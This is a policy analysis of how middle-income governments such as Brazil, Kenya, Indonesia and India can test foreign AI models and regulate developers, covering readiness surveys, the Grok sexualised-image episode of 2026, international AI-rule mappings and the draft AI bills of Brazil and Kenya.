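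The institute's work for Kenya between joint tests is less clear. A team that spends most of its time on an international exercise may have little time for a hospital in Kisumu that wants to know which chatbot to buy. The Network chooses a few tasks that suit ten members, so the results may not help the hospital judge a particular product. The Kenyan government would probably get more from its institute by requiring ministries to consult it before signing a contract for a model.

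Brazil and Indonesia had no institute in the Network as of November 2026, so they lack even the route into joint tests that Kenya has. Brazil has less need of an institute to begin testing, because its many developers already build products on foreign models and run into failures in Portuguese every day. A public body that collected those failures could turn them into test prompts that UK AISI lacks. Indonesia has fewer such developers, but its neighbour Singapore is an experienced tester.

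### How ready 24 countries are

The World Internet Conference published the broadest comparison of governments' preparations in November 2026. Its researchers looked for public evidence of 130 facts about each country, such as whether it has a national safety institute or has ever suspended an AI product. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators and the indicators into six dimensions. On each indicator, they placed every country in one of five tiers, which from highest to lowest are S, A, B, C and D. They treat tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

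| Dimension | A stronger area, with share of countries in tier S or A | A weaker area, with share of countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting and updating standards: about two-thirds | Laws, policies and ethical rules: more than half |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research: nearly half | Controls on deployment: about a fifth |
| Verification and compliance | Disclosure: more than 40% | Incident reporting: about a quarter |
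| Monitoring, warning and response | Spotting risk signals: about two-thirds | Responding to incidents: about 40% |
| Accountability and ecosystem | Rules for AI agents: about a third | Dividing responsibility: about a quarter |
| Cooperation and capacity building | Joining international bodies: more than half | Sharing warnings and joint exercises: under 30% |

Each tier requires a particular combination of facts rather than a points total. On safety research, a country with a national institute or research programme reaches tier B even if that body has published nothing, so an announcement can be enough. To reach tier A, it also needs a published national report on AI safety or risk, plus either dedicated funding or an official method for assessing risk. On testing models against attack, which is the core of an institute's job, fewer than 40% of the countries reached tier A or S.

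Thirteen high-income countries had substantially better overall readiness than the rest. The eight upper-middle-income countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, had made progress on institutions and monitoring risks but were weaker on accountability and cooperation. India was in the lowest-income group with Egypt and Ethiopia. That group's overall readiness was close to the upper-middle-income group's, but it was weaker in technical evaluation, where a safety institute would help most.

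These averages are a poor guide to any of the four countries. China, which hosts several frontier developers, is one of the eight upper-middle-income countries, so that group's average may make Brazil and Indonesia look readier than they are. The lowest group has only three countries, and Ethiopia counts for as much as India in its average. The researchers published no overall score for any country. Kenya was not in the sample, and the researchers warn against applying the results to countries they did not assess.

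The method favours governments that publish their work online. A "no" means that the researchers found no evidence in the places they searched, so a capable team that works in secret, as cyber agencies often do, gets no credit. A country can also score well for having a strategy, an ethics code and a coordinating committee while employing nobody who can test a model. The assessment's leaders come from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge, so non-frontier states are relying partly on an institute in a frontier state even to judge their own readiness.

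### Cheaper routes

A new team can use existing methods. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, guides outside evaluators from choosing a purpose to fixing faulty code. It recommends starting with existing public benchmarks, many of which come ready to run in Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot. Before running one, testers should write down exactly what they want to measure and check whether the benchmark measures it. They should also check that the best models don't all get nearly full marks, and that the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

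Two pieces of its advice matter especially for tests in languages other than English. The first is to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, which would catch an automated judge that is too lenient in Swahili. The second is to make test conditions resemble real use. A health ministry following this advice would test a chatbot on the mixed English and Swahili messages that patients send, including their spelling mistakes.

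The Network expects outside evaluators to be short of money and advises them to weigh the number of test items against their budget. But it does not say whether a smaller version of an evaluation counts as good practice. Kenya could therefore follow the guidance and still have a richer institute dismiss its results because the evaluation was too small.

The guidance also leaves out much of what these governments need most. It does not cover AI agents, how to build a new evaluation, how to interpret the results, or attacks on safeguards, where the language gaps in the joint test were widest. A team in Jakarta could use it to test how well a model answers science questions, but would need other help to write a jailbreak test in Indonesian. The Network may cover some of these areas later. For now, its guidance makes methods easier to borrow but does little to reduce dependence on other countries'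 choice of tests, which is more harmful than dependence on their methods.

Neighbouring countries could share the work that foreign institutes neglect. Malaysia promoted an ASEAN AI Safety Network in 2025, when it chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to which Indonesia belongs. The network would be useful to Indonesia if its members ran tests together. Singapore has the platform and the experience. The Malay prompts from the joint test would be a good start because Malay and Indonesian are closely related. Indonesia would then depend on Singapore, but Singapore has much more reason than Britain to care about scams in Indonesian.

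Countries that pool their testing may do better to choose partners by language than by geography. Kenya shares Kiswahili with Tanzania, and a Brazilian test in Portuguese would be useful in Angola and Mozambique, whereas most of Brazil's neighbours speak Spanish. Pooling works badly for national systems such as Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, because no neighbour can test its code or wants to pay for the testing.

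China offers another source of methods and partners. The Beijing institute has published a safety benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. A government that uses both Chinese and Western tests can compare them, which helps protect it against either side's bias, but it still depends on frontier states for both sets of tests.

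The World Internet Conference recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and testing jointly, and only later explore recognising one another's results. Medicines regulators did something similar, but mutual recognition does little for a country that has no results to offer. A bilateral agreement could be more modest and start sooner. For example, Brazil could write 250 prompts in Portuguese and ask UK AISI to include them the next time it tests a model before release. Brazilian officials would choose what to test without needing access to the model, and UK AISI would get a check in a language it doesn't cover. UK AISI could run the prompts only as long as American developers and the White House continued to let it test models.

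## Legal and economic leverage over developers abroad

A government has leverage over a foreign developer if it can change what the developer does. Claiming legal jurisdiction is much easier. Brazil's main internet law, the Marco Civil, applies to companies abroad if they serve the Brazilian public or if another company in their group has an establishment in Brazil, and any parliament could pass a similar clause. Whether a developer in California changes its product to comply depends on what it would lose by refusing.

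As a rough model, a developer complies when

C < p × (V + F),

where C is the cost of the change, p is the chance that the government carries out its threat, V is the value of the market the developer would lose, and F is the fines it could not avoid paying. Suppose a change costs $20 million and Kenya's market is worth $5 million to the developer. Even a certain ban would not be enough. If five countries with markets of that size demanded the same change, the developer would stand to lose $25 million and would do better to comply. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from past cyber crises, namely that middle powers are stronger together than apart.

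The model also suggests that governments will find it easier to get a company to remove a feature than a capability. Switching off an image tool costs the company little, but retraining an AI model can cost a great deal.

### What each instrument can reach

| Instrument | Whom the government acts on | When it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | The developer | Before release, if the developer will wait for that market |
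| Public procurement | Companies that sell to the state | Before a ministry signs, usually after release |
| Duties on deployers | Businesses that build on the model | Before each product launches, but after the model's release |
| Supervision of banks and telecoms | Licensed firms | Before a licensed firm adopts the model |
| Data protection and consumer law | The developer or its local branch | Mostly after release, sometimes during training |
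| Liability | Anyone with assets a court can reach | After harm, though fear of a lawsuit may work earlier |
| Blocking | Internet providers and app stores | After release |

The European Union has gone furthest in setting conditions on market access. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them against attack, and its AI Office can restrict a model or take it off the market. The effect of such conditions on models sold elsewhere is less clear. Schwab and colleagues relate an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for European customers. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making separate models for separate markets would cost too much. If both are right, other countries benefit only from the European rules that apply to the model itself.

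Governments can use procurement to set requirements for developers without passing a new law. Japan's 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI uses check sheets that require testing before release and again after a major model update. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government. A Kenyan ministry with a small order could not demand as much, but it could still refuse to buy a chatbot unless the seller provided results from tests conducted in Kiswahili.

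Duties on deployers have the advantage that a deployer such as a Brazilian bank cannot leave the country to avoid them. However, the bank can test its own chatbot much better than the underlying model, so the duty works mainly by making the bank ask the developer for evidence. A large bank may get an answer, but a small clinic probably won't.

Supervisors have more influence than the legal form of their guidance suggests. In 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a guidance note that calls for yearly cybersecurity reviews of outside AI providers. Although the note is not a statute, a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Gichana (2026) points out in *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* that the Kenyan central bank's guidelines already cover technological change at banks. Telecoms regulators can also use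 guidance in this way. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government had screened telecoms suppliers on security grounds through guidance that named no company, and that everyone understood which supplier the government meant.

Sector rules cover the events their drafters anticipated, so even a serious AI failure may not trigger any duty to report it if it causes no data breach, outage or suspicious transaction.

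Governments can use data protection law against a developer directly, and occasionally before a model's release, because training uses personal data. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. Meta temporarily withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil, and the agency lifted the order in late August after Meta agreed to inform users and let them object. But this kind of law only helps where personal data are involved, so it is better suited to dealing with doctored photographs of real people than with models that help people write malware.

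Holding a foreign developer liable depends on whether it has assets that a court can reach. In 2024 X, Elon Musk's social network, defied an order from Brazil's Supreme Court to suspend accounts linked to an attempted coup. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) recounts how the court suspended X nationwide and took money from the bank accounts of Starlink, another of Musk's companies, to cover X's fines. X returned that October after complying. A developer with no office, bank account or sister company in a country could ignore such a judgment more easily.

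### Grok, January to April 2026

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced more than 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December, about 23,000 of which appeared to show minors.

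India's IT ministry responded quickly, ordering X on 2 January to review Grok's technology, procedures and governance, according to LexisNexis' *IT Ministry orders X to ‘audit’ and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026). The ministry found X's first reply inadequate. By 11 January, government sources were saying that X had accepted its mistake and that about 3,500 pieces of content had been blocked (LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026)), but blocking them did not stop Grok from making more.

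On 8 January xAI limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Indonesia evidently considered this insufficient. Two days later it became the first country to block Grok, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Malaysia followed on 11 January.

Indonesia began restoring access to Grok on 1 February, 22 days after the block. In a letter to the ministry, X said that it had strengthened technical protections, restricted some features and tightened its policies, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. The ministry promised to keep testing these measures and to block Grok again if they failed. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* describes the restoration as conditional. Malaysia had lifted its own block the week before.

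Brazil did not block Grok but demanded proof from X. In its first letter to the authorities, X's Brazilian branch argued that its operations were limited compared with those of its parent, X Corp, and that Grok's account was like any other user's. If the authorities had accepted this, X might have had the protection that Brazilian law gives platforms for content posted by others. The federal prosecutors (MPF), the consumer secretariat (Senacon) and the data protection agency (ANPD) disagreed in a joint recommendation of 20 January, arguing that X is a co-author of the images because Grok makes them together with the user. They also relied on consumer law, which requires suppliers to prevent harm as well as pay for it.

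The recommendation asked X to immediately stop Grok from making such images and gave it 30 days to set up procedures for finding and deleting existing ones. Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, wanted a suspension and compared the recommendation to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire".

In a further letter on 27 January, X's Brazilian branch claimed that it had no technical or legal means to intervene in the platform. It added that on 20 January X had blocked all users worldwide from making non-consensual images of real people with Grok. It also reported removing 5,300 posts and suspending 730 accounts. Tests by Reuters reporters gave reason to doubt the block. The reporters submitted photographs of themselves in mid-January and again on 27 and 28 January, and Dias reports that Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. Reuters published the results on 3 February, two days after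 Indonesia began restoring access.

ANPD had run its own tests before the recommendation and found X's earlier measures inadequate. On 11 February the three Brazilian authorities concluded that X's later measures were also insufficient (Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026)). They gave X five days to prove what it had done, required monthly reports with figures, and threatened daily fines. In April X's evidence still consisted largely of its own statements, according to Figueiredo's *Brazil’s probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June* (2026).

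If X's account is accurate, the worldwide block came 22 days after the images began to spread and ten days after Indonesia's block. It is hard to say which government prompted it, because several acted within three weeks of one another and xAI had restricted the tool to subscribers before any country blocked it. xAI told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market, according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. A company can therefore satisfy one government without changing what it offers elsewhere.

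Indonesia's block put pressure on X immediately, but it gave the ministry little evidence that Grok was fixed. Brazil's approach was slower and left Brazilians exposed for longer, but it produced tests, figures and a record that other regulators could use. A government could combine the two approaches by blocking first and restoring access only after its own testers had tried to make the banned images and failed.

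Grok was also an unusually easy case for regulators. The harm was visible to anyone with an X account, sexualised images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and the company could stop most of it by restricting one tool. Regulators would find it harder to act on a model's hidden ability to break into payment software, which has none of these features.

Brazil has since tried to act earlier. A decree of 20 May 2026 deals with intimate images made without consent, and under a monitoring plan the government asks AI providers and app stores what they do to prevent them. In August, before the October elections, X (2026) filed a compliance plan for the platform and Grok with Brazil's electoral court, with written commitments on synthetic content, complaints and the platform's recommendation system.

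### AI rules in twenty jurisdictions

Brazil and Indonesia acted against Grok without a general AI law. Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 mapping shows how much law such governments have specifically for general-purpose AI. The researchers chose twenty governments partly by region and language, then scored each on six measures, including economic weight and computing power, to check that the sample covered a wide range. Scores ranged from 3.42 out of 10 for Kenya to 8.15 for France.

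The researchers included an instrument if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, or if its provisions responded to risks specific to such models. They searched each jurisdiction for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded an absence when a completed search found nothing. Claude models helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. By 30 July 2026, the researchers had recorded 101 instruments, 382 provisions and 205 absences.

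Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The European Union has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. Prohibitions target uses of AI nearly four times as often as capabilities. This matters because a regulator can test for a capability before release but can punish a use only after it occurs.

| Country | Kinds of provision found | Binding provisions | Whom the binding law reaches |
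|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | All four | 18 | Courts, election campaigns and people who commit crimes |
| India | All four | 1 | Online platforms |
| Kenya | All four | 0 | Nobody yet |
| Indonesia | Not in the sample | – | – |

The number of topics a country covers can mean little. Kenya covers every topic in the table, but has nothing that a court could enforce. India has 20 provisions in total, but only one on systemic risk.

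Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding and only two require the company that built a model to test it. Those two are in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's Framework Act. Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, which contradicts their own findings on Korea. Brazil, India and Kenya have no such duty.

The mapping probably understates leverage because it leaves out most general law. Brazil relied on its data protection and consumer codes against Grok, but neither would qualify for inclusion because neither is about general-purpose AI. The researchers also coded what the documents require, not what happens in practice, and they warn against generalising from their sample to other countries. Both cautions matter for Indonesia, which is missing from the dataset but took the most drastic action of the four countries.

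### Leicht's criticism and the reply

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that governments outside the United States and China should stop trying to influence how companies develop frontier models. He counts market-entry rules as such attempts, because a rule for a vital market can force a developer to change how it builds its models.

He argues that the "heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." European officials have repeatedly delayed enforcement of the AI Act, and he expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to enlist the US government against it. He adds that using a consumer market to regulate foreign companies works best the first time. Europe's data protection law took hold while few politicians were paying attention, and companies then built their systems around it. Presidents now pay attention to AI, so resistance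 comes before a law can take hold.

Leicht also thinks the attempt does damage, because a country that spends its bargaining power on safer models for the whole world has less left for its own interests. In his view, people who advocate this also lose influence at home, and Americans come to see AI safety as a foreign imposition. He would rather these advocates worked on defences against misuse and on protecting workers from losing income to American AI companies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) make the economic side of this case, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

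Schwab and colleagues reply that these states have mostly made the change Leicht recommends. Most of the states' rules already apply to public agencies, platforms and businesses that use AI, and few apply to developers. Schwab and colleagues see this as a different regulatory design rather than a failure to regulate models. They also find that eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI but only the EU's can act on its findings, a gap they think governments could close without a treaty.

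The reply answers the charge that these governments are wasting their effort on developers, but it does not show that they could influence developers if they tried. Governments may regulate deployers because they prefer to, or because deployers are the only companies they can influence. Giving India's safety institute the power to fine OpenAI would expand India's formal jurisdiction, but it would create leverage only if OpenAI expected India to collect the fine and valued the Indian market enough to comply.

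The events of 2026 support Leicht's argument about frontier development. When the White House wanted American models kept from British testers, Anthropic restricted the UK institute's access, and nothing in British law prevented it. His argument is weaker for products already on sale. X changed Grok after foreign governments objected, though late and perhaps incompletely. The European Commission also negotiated access to Claude Mythos, which suggests that regulators of a large market can still obtain information even if they cannot control development.

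A plan published by the research group Forethought also addresses the dependence that worries Leicht, but puts more weight on bargaining power. It calls for middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, and to insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as US companies. This approach might suit India or Brazil, but Kenya would probably need to join a group of buyers first.

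### Using European and American disclosures

A government that cannot make a developer test its model may still be able to use the results of tests required elsewhere. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, which officials in any country can read.

The EU requires more of developers, but less of the resulting information reaches outsiders. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them adversarially and report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the reporting duty does not require them to tell other governments, such as Kenya's or Brazil's. The EU's code of practice contains the most detailed safety measures, but it binds only the companies that signed it. Leicht doubts that the European rules, for all the effort that went into them, yield much more information than California's.

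The two laws also cover different models. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, while California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>. If Epoch AI's rough estimates are right, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max exceed only the EU threshold.

Other governments could get more out of these laws by asking developers for copies of what they submit. A ministry in Brasília could buy only from suppliers that hand over the test results they have already given the AI Office. This would take a developer little effort, so even a modest contract might be enough, although a company could refuse to share details that would help an attacker. Schwab and colleagues describe another route, in which a country records serious incidents using the code's categories of harm and reports them to the AI Office. The AI Office can demand information from a developer or order it to withdraw a model,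 so a report from Kenya could lead to action that Kenya could not force by itself. But the AI Office is short of staff and money, and it would decide which reports to pursue.

Relying on disclosures made under foreign laws has the same weakness as relying on foreign test results, because both reflect priorities chosen abroad. California's law, for example, concentrates on catastrophic risks, so a developer can comply fully without ever testing its model's medical advice in Kiswahili.

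### Withdrawal, open weights and trade

A developer can respond to a government's demand by leaving the market, as Meta did temporarily in Brazil in 2024. OpenAI would lose much more by leaving Brazil or India, which are among its largest markets, than by leaving Kenya. Leaving would also hurt businesses that had built products on its models. Developers will know that a government can't easily threaten to ban a model its own tax office depends on.

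By contrast, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released. A ministry can still act against companies that host the model, app stores that distribute products built on it and people who use it for crime. Brazil's monitoring plan, for example, includes app stores, but it would not stop a criminal group that runs the model on its own machines.

Trade agreements can limit what a government may demand. On 19 February 2026, less than three weeks after it began restoring access to Grok, Indonesia signed a trade agreement with the United States. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Regional Round-Up* (2026), the agreement cuts American tariffs on selected Indonesian goods from 32% to 19%. In return, Indonesia commits to recognising that the United States adequately protects personal data. It also generally exempts American products from its local-content requirements.

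The data clause matters for AI because an American chatbot usually sends its users' words to servers abroad. Indonesian law allows such transfers if the destination has adequate protection, if the company provides appropriate safeguards, or if the user explicitly consents. Once Indonesia declares American protection adequate, a developer no longer needs safeguards or consent for the transfer, and the planned data protection authority loses a chance to set conditions. No provision in the law firm's summary removes the ministry's power to block a service. When the firm wrote, the agreement still needed ratification, and it was unsettled how the agreement would fit with Indonesia's data protection law.

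The United States has pressured Brazil over digital policy more broadly. In July 2025 President Trump threatened a 50% tariff, partly over Brazilian court orders against American social networks, and the US government opened a trade investigation that covered digital trade and electronic payments, including Pix. Although that dispute was not about AI models, a Brazilian regulator considering a fine for an American developer has reason to take it into account. India dropped a 6% tax on foreign companies' online advertising in April 2025, during trade negotiations with Washington. There is less evidence of American pressure on Kenya. Gichana's article on the Kenyan AI bill has "Geopolitical Pressure" in its title but describes no American trade demand, and its objections concern the cost of compliance and overlap with existing regulators.

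## Comprehensive AI bills in Brazil and Kenya

Brazil and Kenya have each drafted a general AI law, covering systems from hiring software to chatbots. Neither had passed by 5 December 2026. Brazil's bill had been in the lower house of Congress since March 2025, and a Kenyan Senate committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with Kenya's.

### How a risk-based law works

Both bills resemble the EU's AI Act. They sort AI systems by use, attach duties to each class and name an authority to enforce them. Few duties apply to a system that recommends songs, while one that decides who gets a loan needs tests, records and a person who can overrule it. The bills would ban a few uses, such as a government scoring its citizens on their behaviour. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, describe the aim as matching regulation to the risk in a given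 context. They write for Data Privacy Brasil, a research group that contributed to the Brazilian bill and campaigns for it.

This approach suits a product with one purpose, but a frontier model can write a wedding speech, rank job applicants and search payment software for flaws. If the law classes the model by its most dangerous use, an app for wedding speeches must meet the same requirements as a hiring system. If the law classes each product separately, deployers are responsible for their own products, but no one is responsible for what a criminal could do with the model itself.

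Lawmakers have tried to solve this with a separate tier for general-purpose models. It places duties on the developer however people later use the model, usually with extra duties for the riskiest models. To identify those models, the EU uses a threshold of training compute, which is clear but a poor guide to capability. Brazil's bill instead uses a model's likely effects, which are closer to what a government cares about. But someone has to judge those effects before release, and usually only the developer can do so at that stage.

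### What Brazil's bill contains

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced Bill 2338 in 2023, after a committee of jurists had worked on it for a year. Senator Eduardo Gomes then steered it through the Senate. Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*, a report of 3 December 2024, sets out the text article by article. The Senate made small changes over the following week, so the version now in the lower house may differ from the report's text in places. One accepted amendment leaves rules on the circulation of online content to separate legislation.

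The bill does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real conditions. It also exempts systems that serve only national defence. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) wants to narrow the defence exemption so that due process and basic rights still apply.

The bill bans the uses it ranks as riskiest, including manipulating people into harmful behaviour, predicting crime from someone's personality and making sexual images of children. Developers must take measures to prevent these uses of their systems, so this part of the bill would probably have applied to Grok's images of minors.

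The next tier down covers twelve high-risk uses, such as hiring, medical diagnosis, access to public benefits and the control of water or electricity networks. Developers of high-risk systems must test them for safety, and developers or deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before launch. A person turned down by such a system can ask for an explanation and a human review.

All twelve items on the high-risk list are uses of AI, so a model's skill at breaking into software does not make it high-risk. Regulators could add to the list, and one criterion for doing so is a high potential for systemic harm, for example to cybersecurity. But they would first have to consult the public, study the regulatory impact and plan a transition period.

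### The tier for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose and generative models would have to assess the risks they expect, including any "systemic risk". For other systems, Gomes changed this initial assessment from a duty to a voluntary good practice in response to complaints about the burden. He rejected amendments that would have limited the duties for general-purpose models to high-risk systems.

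Brazil's bill defines systemic risk as potential harm from a general-purpose or generative system with a significant impact on fundamental rights. A model that helps criminals steal from bank accounts probably qualifies, since Brazil's constitution protects property and personal data. But the assessment covers the uses a developer can reasonably expect, and a developer could argue that such theft could not reasonably be expected. Naming cyberattacks and biological weapons in the definition would weaken that argument.

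Before selling a model with systemic risk, the developer must describe the model, document the tests it ran to find and manage foreseeable risks, and record the risks it could not remove. It must also publish a summary of the training data and write instructions that deployers can understand.

Under the bill's testing duty, the developer must document "the tests and analyses carried out", as appropriate and technically feasible, but the bill does not specify any test, require an outside evaluator or set a standard the model must meet. A company could run only two easy cyber tests and document those. The bill also does not require the developer to send these documents to a regulator before release.

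Another article requires developers of generative AI to reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, free expression and the reliability of information. Regulators can demand proof of these measures once they have opened a formal case. Developers that offer their models through an API must also cooperate with the companies that build on those models, "to the extent of their participation". A Brazilian bank could use this clause to ask OpenAI for test results, though how much it received would depend on how regulators interpreted that phrase.

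The duties for general-purpose AI also apply to models under free and open-source licences if the developer releases them for commercial purposes. Z.ai gives away its weights but sells access to its models, so it would probably have to comply, while a university that published a model purely for research might not. Regulators can simplify or waive any of these duties depending on the risk.

### Foreign developers, regulators and fines

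The bill defines a developer without regard to nationality, but Gomes's text has no clause on companies based abroad and does not require them to appoint a representative in Brazil. A regulator would have to rely on other laws to establish its authority over a company in California or Beijing. A duty to appoint a representative with the power to answer questions and carry out orders would make it much harder for a company to respond as X's Brazilian branch did in January, when it told the authorities that it had no means to intervene in the platform.

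Under Brazil's bill, the data protection agency (ANPD) would coordinate a national system of regulators (SIA). The central bank would regulate AI in banking, and the health regulator would oversee AI in medicine. ANPD would cover any activity without its own regulator, which probably includes the release of a general-purpose model. Two advisory bodies, one made up of experts and scientists, would support the system.

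The draft caps fines at R$50 million (roughly $10 million) per infraction, or 2% of the company group's revenue in Brazil. Its wording doesn't make clear whether the 2% can exceed R$50 million, which matters only for groups that earn more than R$2.5 billion a year in Brazil. For the hypothetical $20 million change discussed earlier, a $10 million fine would not be enough to make a developer comply, even if it were certain. ANPD's power to suspend a system is a greater threat, because the developer could lose the whole Brazilian market.

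The general-purpose duties would take effect 180 days after the law's publication, but the article containing the penalties and ANPD's emergency powers would take effect only after 730 days. The duty to report serious incidents would also start after 730 days. If Brazil published the law on 1 March 2027, developers would have duties from late August 2027 but face no penalties under it until the end of February 2029. This 18-month gap would give companies and regulators time to prepare, but several generations of frontier models could be released during that time.

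### The bill's path through Congress

A Senate committee approved the text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December. Four senators asked for their votes against it to be recorded, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The bill reached the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, on 17 March 2025.

In December 2025 the executive sent Congress a supplementary bill on the governance system. Brazil's constitution gives the president the sole right to propose most bills that create federal bodies or give them new duties. Without the supplementary bill, a company could challenge ANPD's role on the ground that a senator had proposed it.

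The Chamber did not hold the votes planned for May 2026 and postponed them until after the October elections. On 1 October 2026, the bill was still under discussion there, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

A new Congress takes office in February 2027. The Chamber then archives many unfinished bills, but its rules exempt those from the Senate or the president, so both AI bills should survive. If the Chamber amends the Senate's bill, the amendments go back to the Senate. Brazil is therefore unlikely to have penalties under this law before 2029.

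### Brazil's interim regulators

ANPD already acts on AI where personal data are involved, as it did against Meta's training in 2024 and Grok in 2026. It also enforces a law on children's safety online that took effect in March 2026. This work gives the agency experience with foreign technology companies, but its staff have worked mainly on privacy. The bill would give the executive two years to provide the resources ANPD needs for its larger role. To judge a developer's account of its cyber tests, ANPD would need staff who can run such tests themselves.

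The electoral court writes its own rules for each election and does not have to wait for Congress. Since 2024 it has required campaigns to label AI-generated content and has banned deepfakes of candidates. Loss of office is a possible penalty, so candidates have good reason to comply. The rules also apply to platforms, and X filed its compliance plan for Grok with the court before the October vote. But the court's authority is limited to elections, so it could act against a fake video of a candidate but not against a model that finds flaws in payment software.

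### What Kenya's bill contains

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, Senate Bill No. 4 of 2026, appeared on 19 February and had its first reading on 2 April. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the bill would create an AI Commissioner with an independent office. The president would choose the Commissioner from three candidates put forward by the Public Service Commission, subject to Parliament's approval. The Commissioner would serve a five-year term, renewable once.

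The Commissioner could inspect premises, systems and records, demand information from AI providers, and summon people to give evidence. The Commissioner could also issue enforcement notices and impose fines. The inspection powers would be broader than ANPD's under the Brazilian bill, because the digest does not limit them to high-risk systems.

The Commissioner would sort systems into four classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The unacceptable class is for systems that pose severe threats, with details left to later regulations. The high-risk class covers whole sectors, including healthcare, education, finance, security and agriculture, so a chatbot that tells farmers when to plant maize could fall into the same class as one that suggests a diagnosis.

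Anyone who provides or deploys a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights beforehand, keep records, and protect it against cyberattacks. Where AI affects jobs, providers would also have to estimate the losses and help retrain workers.

The digest describes no separate tier for general-purpose models, so the Commissioner would have to fit a frontier model into classes designed for particular systems and sectors. The digest also mentions no rule for providers abroad, although the power to demand information applies to AI providers in general. A Nairobi hospital that used a foreign model would clearly have duties, but the developer's duties to the Commissioner are much less clear.

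Deploying an unacceptable system, or a high-risk one without the required assessment, could bring a fine of up to KSh5 million (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence would also be guilty. The maximum fine for obstructing the Commissioner is only KSh1 million (less than $8,000), with up to six months in prison, so a foreign company with no staff in Kenya might well find it cheaper to ignore the Commissioner's questions than to answer them.

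### The Senate committee's recommendation

In July 2026 the Kenyan government was still planning a dedicated AI bill and a tighter cybercrime law, according to *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026). By 16 October a Senate committee had rejected Nyamu's bill. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) attributes the rejection to concern that harsh penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation.

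Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that the committee had recommended the Senate not proceed with the bill, arguing that AI legislation should wait for a national policy. The recommendation does not formally end the bill, but a bill without its committee's support has poor prospects, and this one would also need the National Assembly's approval.

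A policy could settle questions that the bill leaves open, such as who should test foreign models and whether the existing safety institute should advise the Commissioner. But it would not oblige companies to answer a regulator's questions. Kenya has had a national AI strategy since March 2025, so another document without legal force may add little unless it comes with a date for a new bill.

### A new model that is much better at cyberattacks

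Suppose both bills have passed as drafted and are fully in force, and a developer with no office in Brazil or Kenya releases a model far better than earlier ones at breaking into corporate networks.

Neither bill would require the developer to tell the national authority anything before the release. Brazil's bill would at least require the developer to document its tests and the remaining risks, but it could keep those records in California. W, the months of advance notice in the earlier calculation of how long banks have to prepare, would still be zero in both countries.

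After the release, ANPD could open a case and demand proof that the developer had reduced the foreseeable risks. The developer might reply that this duty concerns fundamental rights, free expression and the environment, not network security. ANPD could answer that a stolen medical record violates a patient's privacy, and it would probably be right, but the argument would take time. ANPD's power to audit covers high-risk systems and those with significant legal effects, so it might have to reclassify the model before auditing it, which requires giving the developer notice and a chance to respond. The bill sets no deadline for any of these steps.

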